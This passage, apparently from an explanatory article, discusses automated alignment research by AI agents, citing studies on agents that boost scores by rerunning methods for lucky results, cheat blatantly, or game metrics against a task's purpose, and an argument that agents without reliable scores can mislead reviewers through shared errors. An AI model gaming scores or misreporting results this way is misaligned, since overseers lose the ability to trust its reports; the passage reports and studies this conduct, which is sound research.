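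The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. None of those attempts became a reported result. Researchers at Arcadia Impact had more trouble, according to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Their agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and often raised the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an earlier Anthropic study, agents looked for ways to train a model without access to the correct labels. It reports that they closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on those labels, for about $18,000. But the agents could make progress because Anthropic had the correct labels and used them to score the results.

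These agents could succeed without good judgement about which idea to try, because testing a bad one took only half an hour on one graphics processor. The human proposals that Baig and colleagues used as a starting point were for four-month projects with computing budgets of up to $15,000 a month. Testing one could therefore cost $60,000, so an agent cannot try 150 of them and keep the best.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents doing research without a reliable score can also mislead the people who depend on it, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may make them too. If five studies each have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong once in 100,000 cases. That rises to one in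 ten if the studies share an assumption and are wrong only when it is wrong.
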